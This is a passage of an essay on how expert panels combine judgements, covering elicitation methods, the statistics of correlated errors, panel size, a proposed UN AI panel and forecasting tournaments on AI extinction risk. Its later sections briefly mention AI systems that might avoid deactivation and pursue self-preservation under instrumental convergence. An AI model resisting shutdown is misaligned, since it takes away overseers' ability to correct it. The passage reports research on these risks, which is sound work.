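In the student experiment, members' initial preferences largely determined the group's choice. When three of the four members started with the same favourite, the group chose that candidate in 24 of 25 cases. When two agreed and the others were split, the group chose the pair's candidate in 13 of 16 cases.

In a real meeting, people reveal their preferences one at a time, which gives early speakers extra influence. If two people support a conclusion, an undecided colleague may take their agreement as evidence and join them. The next person then hears three people in favour, although only two of them formed their view independently. A chair who speaks first could start the same process. Stasser and Titus did not vary the speaking order, so their figures show the influence of an initial majority, not of speaking order.

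Deferring to the most distinguished person on a panel can do harm because distinction does not reliably go with accuracy. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels by Mark Burgman and colleagues, which compared the members' ratings of one another with their performance. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can also produce combined estimates with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy. So most panels probably include someone whose ranges deserve trust, but the other members cannot reliably identify that person.

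### Rounds, written reasons and a facilitator

Organisers of a Delphi study keep the experts apart to limit the influence of status and speaking order. After each round, the organisers circulate the answers and written reasons without names, and every expert can revise their answers. The study ends after a planned number of rounds or when the answers settle.

The revisions are hard to interpret. An expert who moves towards the group's median may have read a good argument or may simply dislike being the outlier, and the final numbers look the same either way. Colson and Cooke warn that methods that rely on interaction can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics. The written reasons offer a partial check, because a revision justified by a new fact deserves more weight than one justified by the median.

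In the IDEA protocol, experts make a private estimate, discuss the question without having to agree, and then make a second private estimate. An early speaker cannot anchor the first estimate, the discussion gives experts a chance to share information that others lack, and the second estimate lets a junior member disagree privately with a famous professor. It can also help to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because experts do not yet have a best guess to anchor their range.

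The Sheffield method, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, does aim for agreement. The experts review the evidence together and then write down their ranges privately. A facilitator shows the group all the ranges and asks those who differ most to explain themselves. The group then works towards one probability distribution. The facilitator draws the curve, reads out some of its implications, and adjusts it until the group accepts it. Members have to agree that an impartial outsider could reasonably believe it after listening to the whole discussion, even if their own opinions differ.

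This procedure is the closest of the three to how a panel agrees on a sentence. It also exposes the experts to the pressures that Delphi organisers try to avoid, so it relies heavily on the facilitator to draw out quiet members and restrain talkative ones.

None of these procedures corrects a badly worded question, because everyone in the group answers the same one. Organisers can reduce the problem by splitting vague terms into parts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a page on an expert ranking of AI risks, divides responsibility for a risk into an actor's obligation to address it, its capability to do so, and its causal influence on the harm. An expert who thinks governments have a duty to act but lack the skills can then say both. Organisers can also give each half of the group a different wording. AI Impacts does this, which is how it found the 56-year gap.

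### Cooke's test for experts

Organisers of Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield panels can weight every expert equally. Cooke's classical model, also known as structured expert judgement, weights experts by their performance on a test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this approach as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which data can contradict.

The organisers first write seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts do not know. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a 5% point, which she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a 95% point. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, and if she is calibrated, the bands will contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values respectively.

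Take an expert who answers 20 seed questions. The bands should contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values, but they contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. For each band, the organisers multiply the observed count by the natural logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count:

- each outer band gives 4 × ln(4/1) = 5.545
- each inner band gives 6 × ln(6/9) = −2.433

The four results add up to about 6.22, and doubling that gives a test statistic of about 12.4. The organisers compare this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (four bands, minus one because the counts must add up to 20) and get a p-value of about 0.006, which is her statistical accuracy. If her ranges were accurate measures of her uncertainty, she would do this badly only about six times in a thousand. The approximation is rough with so few questions, but the p-value is low enough that the conclusion holds. Her medians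 are fine, with ten true values on each side, but her ranges are much too narrow because eight true values fell outside them instead of the expected two.

Excessive caution lowers an expert's accuracy score much less than overconfidence does. If all 20 true values had landed in the inner bands, ten in each, the statistic would be about 4.2 and the p-value about 0.24. An expert could therefore protect her score by giving uselessly wide ranges. To discourage this, the organisers multiply the accuracy score by an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their combined scores.

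Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that invasive species from ships had done in the North American Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, on topics such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, before government agencies published the figures. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equal-weight average of all nine scored 0.044. The performance-weighted combination scored 0.928 and used only two of the nine experts. On the questions the study set out to answer, the two combinations gave similar median estimates, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

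The model often discards even more of the panel. In 13 of the 33 studies, one version of it gave all the weight to a single expert, usually because adding anyone else would only have diluted the best performer's answers. An engineering firm can accept that result, but the UN panel would be unlikely to give zero weight to 39 members appointed by the General Assembly.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

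The score of 0.928 is less impressive than it looks, because the organisers used the same 13 questions to choose the experts and to grade the result. If a hundred people guess the results of coin tosses, the best two will have excellent records by luck alone. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008, starting a long dispute over whether performance weights beat a simple average out of sample, meaning on questions not used to set the weights.

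The true answers to the questions that matter are usually unavailable, so researchers use cross-validation. They compute the weights from some of the seed questions, score the weighted combination on the rest, and repeat with different splits. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* reports that in 2014 Eggstaff and colleagues did this for a large collection of studies. It presents the ratios of performance-weighted to equal-weighted scores for 62 studies as clear support for performance weights. Colson and Cooke likewise conclude that performance weighting is more accurate and more informative overall.

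These findings come largely from people close to the method. *Resources* is the magazine of Resources for the Future, the institute where Cooke worked, and Mazzuchi, one of Eggstaff's co-authors, also writes with Cooke. These researchers also measure success with the model's own scores. Most of the 33 studies had about ten seed questions, so each split leaves few questions for setting the weights and even fewer for checking them, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Performance weights probably beat equal weights on average for questions similar to the seed questions. The size of the advantage is less certain, and judging by the Great Lakes study, it may show up more in the width of the ranges than in the central estimate.

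Organisers who weight all experts equally still have to choose between a median and a mean. Colson and Cooke cite work by Hora and colleagues, who found that the median of experts' percentile estimates works well if the experts are calibrated and independent, but that the mean does better if they are not. AI specialists read the same papers, so their judgements may not be independent, and there is little reason to expect them to be better calibrated than the 320 experts in the earlier studies. The median's resistance to outliers may therefore be a drawback, because one of the outliers could be right.

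### Finding seed questions for a catastrophe

A seed question has to come from the expert's own field and closely resemble the real question. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are useless because experts do no better than other people on them, and the answers do not predict performance in the expert's own subject. The Great Lakes organisers wanted to know about fish catches in 2025, so they could ask about catches in 2006.

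There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, so organisers could write seed questions about related quantities, such as the next leading model's score on a published test or the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks an agency will report next year. Good answers would show that an expert understands the near future of the technology, but, as with a forecaster's record, they would not show that the skill carries over to judging loss of control. The form of the answer is also a problem, because a range for the fish catch can be checked against the figure an agency eventually publishes, but no published figure will give the probability of a single catastrophe.

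Colson and Cooke's criteria for when to use expert judgement suggest further doubts. Their ideal subject is something like the toxicity of a new chemical in humans, which scientists could in principle measure and for which they have related results, such as those from animals. They consider elicitation inappropriate where a field has no relevant expertise or measurements, and they cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Some AI risks are fairly similar to the toxicity case. For example, researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with a laboratory task, and an expert can extrapolate from there. But loss of control depends on the decisions of companies, governments and users, and on systems whose behaviour developers do not fully understand. Colson and Cooke add that reviewers will reject the weights if they do not believe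 that the seed questions measure the right skill, and it would be hard to persuade reviewers of this for loss of control.

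## Does a larger panel reach a better conclusion?

Cooke's method gave no weight to seven of the nine Great Lakes specialists and still produced much the same central estimates as the full group. It is therefore unclear how much most of the experts behind a report by 40 or 100 people contributed. If a panel simply averages its members' estimates, the benefit of adding more members depends mainly on how similar their mistakes are.

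### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, and each estimate equals the true value plus an error. Over many questions, each expert's errors average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error). Any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus two covariances for every pair. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the errors add up to something with variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

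variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If each expert's estimate has variance s² and their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the average of n estimates has variance s²/n, so the average of a hundred experts has a hundredth of the variance of one expert's estimate. If every pair of experts' errors has the same positive correlation r, the variance of the average never falls below rs², however many experts join.

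The effective number of experts is how many fully independent experts would give the same precision as the real panel. Call it k. Setting s²/k equal to the variance above gives

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

which can never exceed 1/r.

| Experts on the panel | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.3 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.82 |
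| 40 | 8.16 | 3.15 | 1.95 |
| 75 | 8.93 | 3.23 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.33 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, going from 10 experts to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent expert. If one expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of ten experts' estimates is typically wrong by about 6.1 points, and the average of a hundred by about 5.5.

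*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies a more general form of this problem, with special attention to errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables). It finds that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) likewise shows that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, where k is at most m, and describes high correlation among experts as typical. Experts' judgments are correlated partly because they draw on the same information, a cause analysed in *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987). For example, if ten experts have all read the same laboratory study, each of their judgments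 partly reflects that one study.

The formula also shows why the choice of the next member matters so much. For a panel of 40 with r = 0.3, another expert of the same kind raises the effective number from 3.150 to 3.154. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can raise it to 4.15, but only if the panel gives her about a quarter of the weight. If she gets the same 1/41 share as everyone else, it rises to 3.30. Even an outsider with five times the error variance can add 0.2 if the panel weights her correctly, which is slightly more than any number of further insiders could add. Few committees would give a newcomer a quarter of the weight, so in practice they gain much less from an outsider than they could.

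### An error that everyone shares

A shared error, such as one that comes from trusting a flawed test, enters the formula as a bias b. If every member's estimates run too high by b, so does their average, and the expected squared error becomes

b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

and b² stays the same whatever n is. Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides, gives an equivalent formula, with squared bias, variance and covariance as separate terms.

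If b is 8 points, s is 10 and r is still 0.3, the typical error (the square root of the expression above) is 12.8 points for one expert, 10.0 for ten and 9.7 for a hundred. Finding out that the test is flawed and correcting for it would reduce the ten experts' error to 6.1 points. A panel with spare money should therefore usually spend it on checking the evidence before appointing more members.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the experts are equally good, every pair is equally correlated, each gets the same weight, and the question has a numerical answer. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring r for a real panel would require many questions with known answers, and the AI panels spend much of their time on questions whose answers aren't known. Discussion can also lower s² by correcting individual mistakes and raise r by making members think more alike.

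A written report also differs from an average. If a virologist shows that an influential study is worthless, the writers can delete it from the report. In an average of 40 estimates, her discovery would move the result by only a fortieth of the change in her own estimate, although one very extreme estimate can still move a mean a long way. Writing can also make shared errors worse, because everyone edits the same draft and a mistaken framing in the first version may survive many rounds of comments on its details. The formula is therefore a guide to what panel size alone can achieve, but it doesn't predict how accurate a report will be.

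### Page's theorem and how people misread it

The outsider in the panel of 40 was valuable because her mistakes differed from everyone else's. Page's diversity prediction theorem expresses the general point as an equation:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the variance of the estimates around their own average. Suppose three experts forecast how many AI-assisted cyberattacks an agency will record next year. They say 40, 55 and 70, and the true number is 50. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their mean forecast is 55, and their squared distances from it are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. Subtracting 150 from 175 leaves 25, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

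Page applies the equation to a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight, which the statistician Francis Galton studied. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the crowd's mean was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, but the mean was off by less than one pound.

The diversity prediction theorem holds for any set of numbers, so it needs no experimental support. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average has a smaller expected error than one answer picked at random, and that this remains true for many measures of error besides squared error. Romaniega (2023) calls it a basic mathematical error to argue that a panel should recruit for disagreement on the grounds that a larger diversity term means a smaller collective error, and stresses that ability and diversity have asymmetric roles.

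The three forecasters show why. If the one who said 70 is replaced by one who says 100, diversity rises from 150 to 650, but the members' average squared error rises from 175 to 875, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 225. Recruiting for disagreement makes this panel worse because the new member is also much less accurate. The group's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error, so lowering that average reduces the maximum possible group error, which increasing diversity does not guarantee.

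Disagreement helps a panel when its members' estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Nobody knows in advance where the truth lies, so organisers have to look for people with different training and evidence and hope that their errors differ too. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Page's theorem only rearranges a standard statistical identity. That is correct, and it is also why the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular panel is usefully diverse.

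### Small groups of good judges

The first few people bring most of the benefit of averaging. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a classroom exercise in which Jack Soll asks students to estimate the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. One randomly chosen student is wrong by $45 on average. Averaging two students' estimates reduces the error to $35, and averaging three reduces it to $30. According to Soll, going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from ten to fifty.

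A well-chosen small group can even beat a large one. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, a 2014 paper by Soll, Albert Mannes and Richard Larrick, tested this partly on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional economic forecasters. Adding randomly chosen forecasters always improved accuracy. But when forecasters were ranked by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten beat the average of the whole panel, and accuracy fell as lower-ranked forecasters were added. Simulations and 90 existing data sets suggested that even five knowledgeable judges do well across many kinds of question.

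*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a similar result for 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. Its method scores each judge relative to the group and drops those who make the combined forecast worse. It outperformed both a simple average and an average weighted only by each judge's accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri also found that the organisers of a large prediction contest could pick in advance a subgroup that did better than the whole crowd.

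The correlation formula helps to explain why expert selection can have such a large effect. With a correlation of r = 0.3 between experts' errors and a typical error of 10 points each, 40 experts are together as accurate as five experts with a typical error of 8.5 points each. If the errors were independent, the five would need a typical error of 3.5 points to match the 40. So the more correlated the errors are, the easier it is for a few slightly better judges to match a larger panel.

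All of these selected groups depended on a record of past performance. Nobody has such a record for predicting loss of control, whereas economic forecasters are scored every quarter. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, warn that weighting people's judgments by poor estimates of their skill can be less accurate than taking a simple average. An AI panel that kept only its five best members would probably have to choose them by reputation, which is a poor guide to accuracy. The research therefore gives a stronger reason to doubt very large panels than to trust any particular small one.

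### How many experts do elicitation guides recommend?

People who run expert elicitations generally recommend panels in the single figures or low teens. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, conclude from simulations and experiments that five to 12 experts are enough for a fairly robust equal-weight average. With fewer than five, one outlier has too much influence, and each expert beyond the twelfth adds very little. The IDEA and Sheffield methods also limit panel size because they need everyone to talk at length, and a facilitator struggles with a larger group. Cooke's method has no theoretical maximum, but for practical reasons the current advice for all three methods is four to ten experts, plus a few extra in case people drop out.

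Other guides recommend similar panel sizes. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) suggests at least six experts and says the benefit of adding more tails off after 12, though there is no absolute rule. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* found recommendations in the literature of at least four, three to five, and six to 12 experts, and chose a target of eight.

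These figures agree fairly well with the formula. At r = 0.3, five experts provide about two-thirds of the precision that an unlimited number could, and 12 provide more than four-fifths. But an organiser can follow the guidance on numbers and still choose experts who are very similar to one another. *Bayesian Hierarchical Framework from Expert Elicitation*, a study of South African coal mines, used six experts, the minimum in the range it quotes from a 2006 symposium. It found them partly by asking experts to recommend others. People who recommend each other may well share training and employers, so the six may have provided only as much precision as a rather smaller number of independent experts.

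Some organisers deliberately exceed the recommended panel size of four to ten people. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, on the spread of an oyster parasite, involved 20 because its organisers wanted a margin for dropouts, help writing the questions, and as much diversity as possible.

The guidance applies to groups that answer one set of related questions, whereas an international assessment covers much more. A panel of 40 might cover ten subjects, from biological weapons to employment. If every member worked on two, each subject would have eight people on average, well within the recommended range. Total headcount is therefore a poor measure of whether a panel is too big or too small. A more useful measure is how many people with relevant knowledge judged a particular finding.

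### What a large panel does better

The clearest reason to have a larger panel is that it can cover more subjects. A panel of eight is unlikely to include specialists in cybersecurity, virology, labour economics, child development and agriculture who between them also read research in Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and French and know how people use AI in both Lagos and London. If a field is missing, the report could leave out a whole risk, and the variance formula does not account for such omissions. But an organiser who needs an Arabic-speaking labour economist should appoint one, because adding people at random is an inefficient way to find her.

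Large groups also catch more mistakes. One reader is enough to catch a wrong citation, so the limit on the benefit of averaging does not apply. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten readers, 87% with 40 and over 99% with a hundred. This is probably the best statistical argument for having many reviewers, but it is weaker for errors that only specialists can notice. If only five of the hundred readers could notice the error, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one does is 23%.

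A third benefit is that governments may take a report more seriously if it involved people from their own region, since a minister can less easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few foreign academics. This seems plausible, but readers may trust a diverse panel less when they see its members disagree. In ongoing research described by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, participants imagined owning a retail company and getting advice from four consultants. Participants who saw only the consultants' specialisms preferred a mixed group. Those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who gave similar answers, although mixed groups naturally disagreed more. A panel that wants to be believed therefore has an incentive to advertise its members' variety and play down their disagreements, even though those disagreements are the main reason to want varied members.

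### Large panels and small writing teams

Larger panels are harder to coordinate. A panel of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to settle a disagreement, a panel of 40 contains 780, and a panel of 100 contains 4,950. Large panels split into groups to make the work manageable, but this leaves fewer people able to notice when two chapters contradict each other.

Each member also feels less responsible for the report as the panel grows. Members may assume that someone else has checked the sources, and nobody in particular has to answer for a bad sentence. This would undo much of a larger panel's advantage in catching errors. A hundred casual readers who each have a 1% chance of noticing a mistake have a 63% chance of catching it between them, about the same as the 64% chance for twenty careful readers who each have a 5% chance.

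A hundred people cannot write a paragraph together, so a small core writes and the others comment. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, for example, had a writing team of just over 30 among its advertised 100-plus experts. Readers who see such a number should distinguish three roles that contribute different things.

Writers decide what evidence to include, how to interpret it and how confidently to state the result, so the effective number of experts behind a finding depends mostly on them. A single chapter may have three or four writers with similar backgrounds.

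Reviewers mainly check what others have written. A hundred of them can make a report much more factually reliable, if they read the relevant section and the writers act on what they find. They influence its judgements less, because they respond to a draft that already takes a position. A reader would learn more from the number of comments that led to a change than from the number of reviewers.

Endorsements show that many people are willing to be associated with a text, which is useful political information. But endorsers have all seen the same conclusions before signing, and often one another's names as well. Unless they examined the evidence themselves, a thousand endorsements of a text by ten writers are closer to ten independent judgements than to a thousand.

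### The Oxford proposal for a UN panel

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed giving different jobs to different bodies to get the benefits of both large and small groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the proposal in April 2025 in response to the first draft of the UN resolution on the panel.

| Body | Members | Main task | Meetings |
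|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council | 40 states | Approve the experts and the final report | 3 a year |
| Expert Committee | 15–20 experts | Oversee the working groups and draft the annual report | Monthly |
| Four working groups | 15–20 experts each | Review the research and write reports every six months | Every two weeks |

The working groups would cover AI capabilities and risks, AI's impacts, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. Expert Committee members could not have current ties to government or industry, but each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, and two-thirds of the council could change the wording of the annual report.

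The plan calls for 75 to 100 experts. If they averaged their estimates as one body, with r = 0.3, they would be equivalent to 3.23 to 3.26 independent experts. A single working group of 15 would already be equivalent to 2.88, so nearly all the statistical benefit would come from the first group. The case for having four groups depends on coverage, and it is strong because studying dangerous capabilities and studying farming require different people. But 15 to 20 is more than elicitation guides recommend for a group that has to discuss everything, so each working group would probably have to divide again.

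Because the four groups study different subjects, they would not provide four independent opinions on any one finding. The proposal does not ask any two groups to answer the same question separately and compare results. Morse and colleagues also suggest the UK's AI Security Institute as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, to ensure "harmony" with the *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat the institute houses. This would save effort and avoid confusing contradictions, but it would also make the two reports more likely to repeat the same mistake.

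The council of 40 states is the largest single body and adds the least to accuracy. Morse and colleagues defend it by arguing that governments' support will bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy. That is a reasonable use of a large group, but the council could also rewrite findings. If all 40 states voted, 27 could overrule the Expert Committee on a sentence, and since governments often vote in blocs, those 27 votes might represent only a few separate judgements. A council limited to footnotes would keep much of the political benefit without giving its members control of the science. Morse and colleagues let the council rewrite findings in order to encourage political support, and set the two-thirds threshold so that a single government could not hold up a yearly report.

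The workload would be heavy because the schedule amounts to roughly 120 formal meetings a year, mostly of experts with other full-time jobs. Morse and colleagues expect that some experts might leave after a short period. They propose institutional vice-chairs partly so that each group keeps its experience when members leave.

The General Assembly eventually chose a structure with no council of states. This prevents governments from voting on the wording, but it leaves 40 people to do both the specialist reviews and the synthesis, which the Oxford plan would have divided among as many as 100.

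## How much do the conclusions depend on who is chosen?

The averaging formula assumes that all the experts come from one pool, but organisers choose between several pools of qualified people, and these pools disagree widely about the most serious AI risks. In one large study, the median answers of two groups differed by a factor of eight. In a smaller study, whose organisers deliberately recruited people with opposing views, the medians differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

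### Domain experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. About half of the 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and discussed them in teams. The institute paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what others would forecast.

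In the forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The figure of roughly 3% that they cite therefore reflects only the AI experts' answers. Part of the gap comes from different expectations about timing. When superforecasters assumed that AI would reach or transform most human work by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled.

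The groups also disagreed about other dangers. According to the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowing a lot about AI is no reason to worry more about nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably reflects a general tendency to expect disaster.

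Readers' comments under the post quote more details about the participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, though nobody has tested this. Specialists with less interest in the subject, or less time, might have given a different median.

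Some of the gap could also come from how people turn "very unlikely" into a number. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

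Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think the participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

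Several participants who commented on the post blamed the format instead. They had exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. A panel that meets in person might do better.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested that hope in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes the project, which recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were domain experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

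Over eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not all its members credited the sceptics. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the remaining gap.

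The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would reduce their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So most of the disagreement may remain even after a few more years of evidence.

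Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

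But the two sides gave similar answers to a broader question. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Many sceptics also considered their own low estimates for this century worryingly high. A panel of these people would have disagreed sharply about the probability of extinction by 2100, but might have agreed that AI deserves serious precautions.

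Scientists who work with their opponents do sometimes change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of researchers who had done this, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could run experiments together, but AI panels, like the forecasters, cannot do that for a catastrophe in 2100, so on this kind of question members will probably keep the opinions they bring to the first meeting.

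### Why do AI experts disagree?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who research AI or work with it. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

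The table shows the average answers to five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
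| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These gaps are large, but the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since every one is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

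Field suggests that sceptics doubt the risks partly because they have not read the safety literature. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. (The 21% whom the abstract describes as having heard of it are those who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

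Even this weak relationship might exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Whatever the cause, a chair who requires candidates to know the safety literature will tend to get a panel that is more concerned than the field as a whole. Without that requirement, some members will be judging arguments they have never read.

Respondents also read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then answered again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions changed only slightly whichever text people read, but only 87 respondents completed this part, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

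Some answers seem to conflict. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both statements.

### Who has been right so far?

If one side had predicted the past few years much better, organisers could simply appoint more people from that side. In 2025, the institute checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. It reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

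Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the domain experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had given an average chance of 24.6% to this outcome and the actual results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

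The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also made the larger error on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They may simply have expected faster progress in every kind of technology, which happened to be more accurate for AI.

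The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were close to zero. Picking the best short-term forecasters would therefore have done little to help organisers decide whether to appoint people who were more or less worried about extinction. This is also the best evidence so far on whether seed questions about near-term AI could identify good judges of catastrophic risk. The result is discouraging, though 38 questions on several subjects are a small test.

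The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds when their forecasts fail. In a series of separate surveys, the average could change just because different people replied.

### A panel of 40 with two camps

Suppose a panel of 40 reports a single number for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Its concerned members all say 25% and its sceptics all say 0.1%, which were the two groups' median estimates at the start of the eight-week project. This example is simplified, because a real panel would have many opinions in between.

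The table includes a third way of combining the answers, the geometric mean. The organisers multiply the 40 estimates together and take the fortieth root. This gives low estimates more influence than they have in an ordinary mean.

| Concerned members | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
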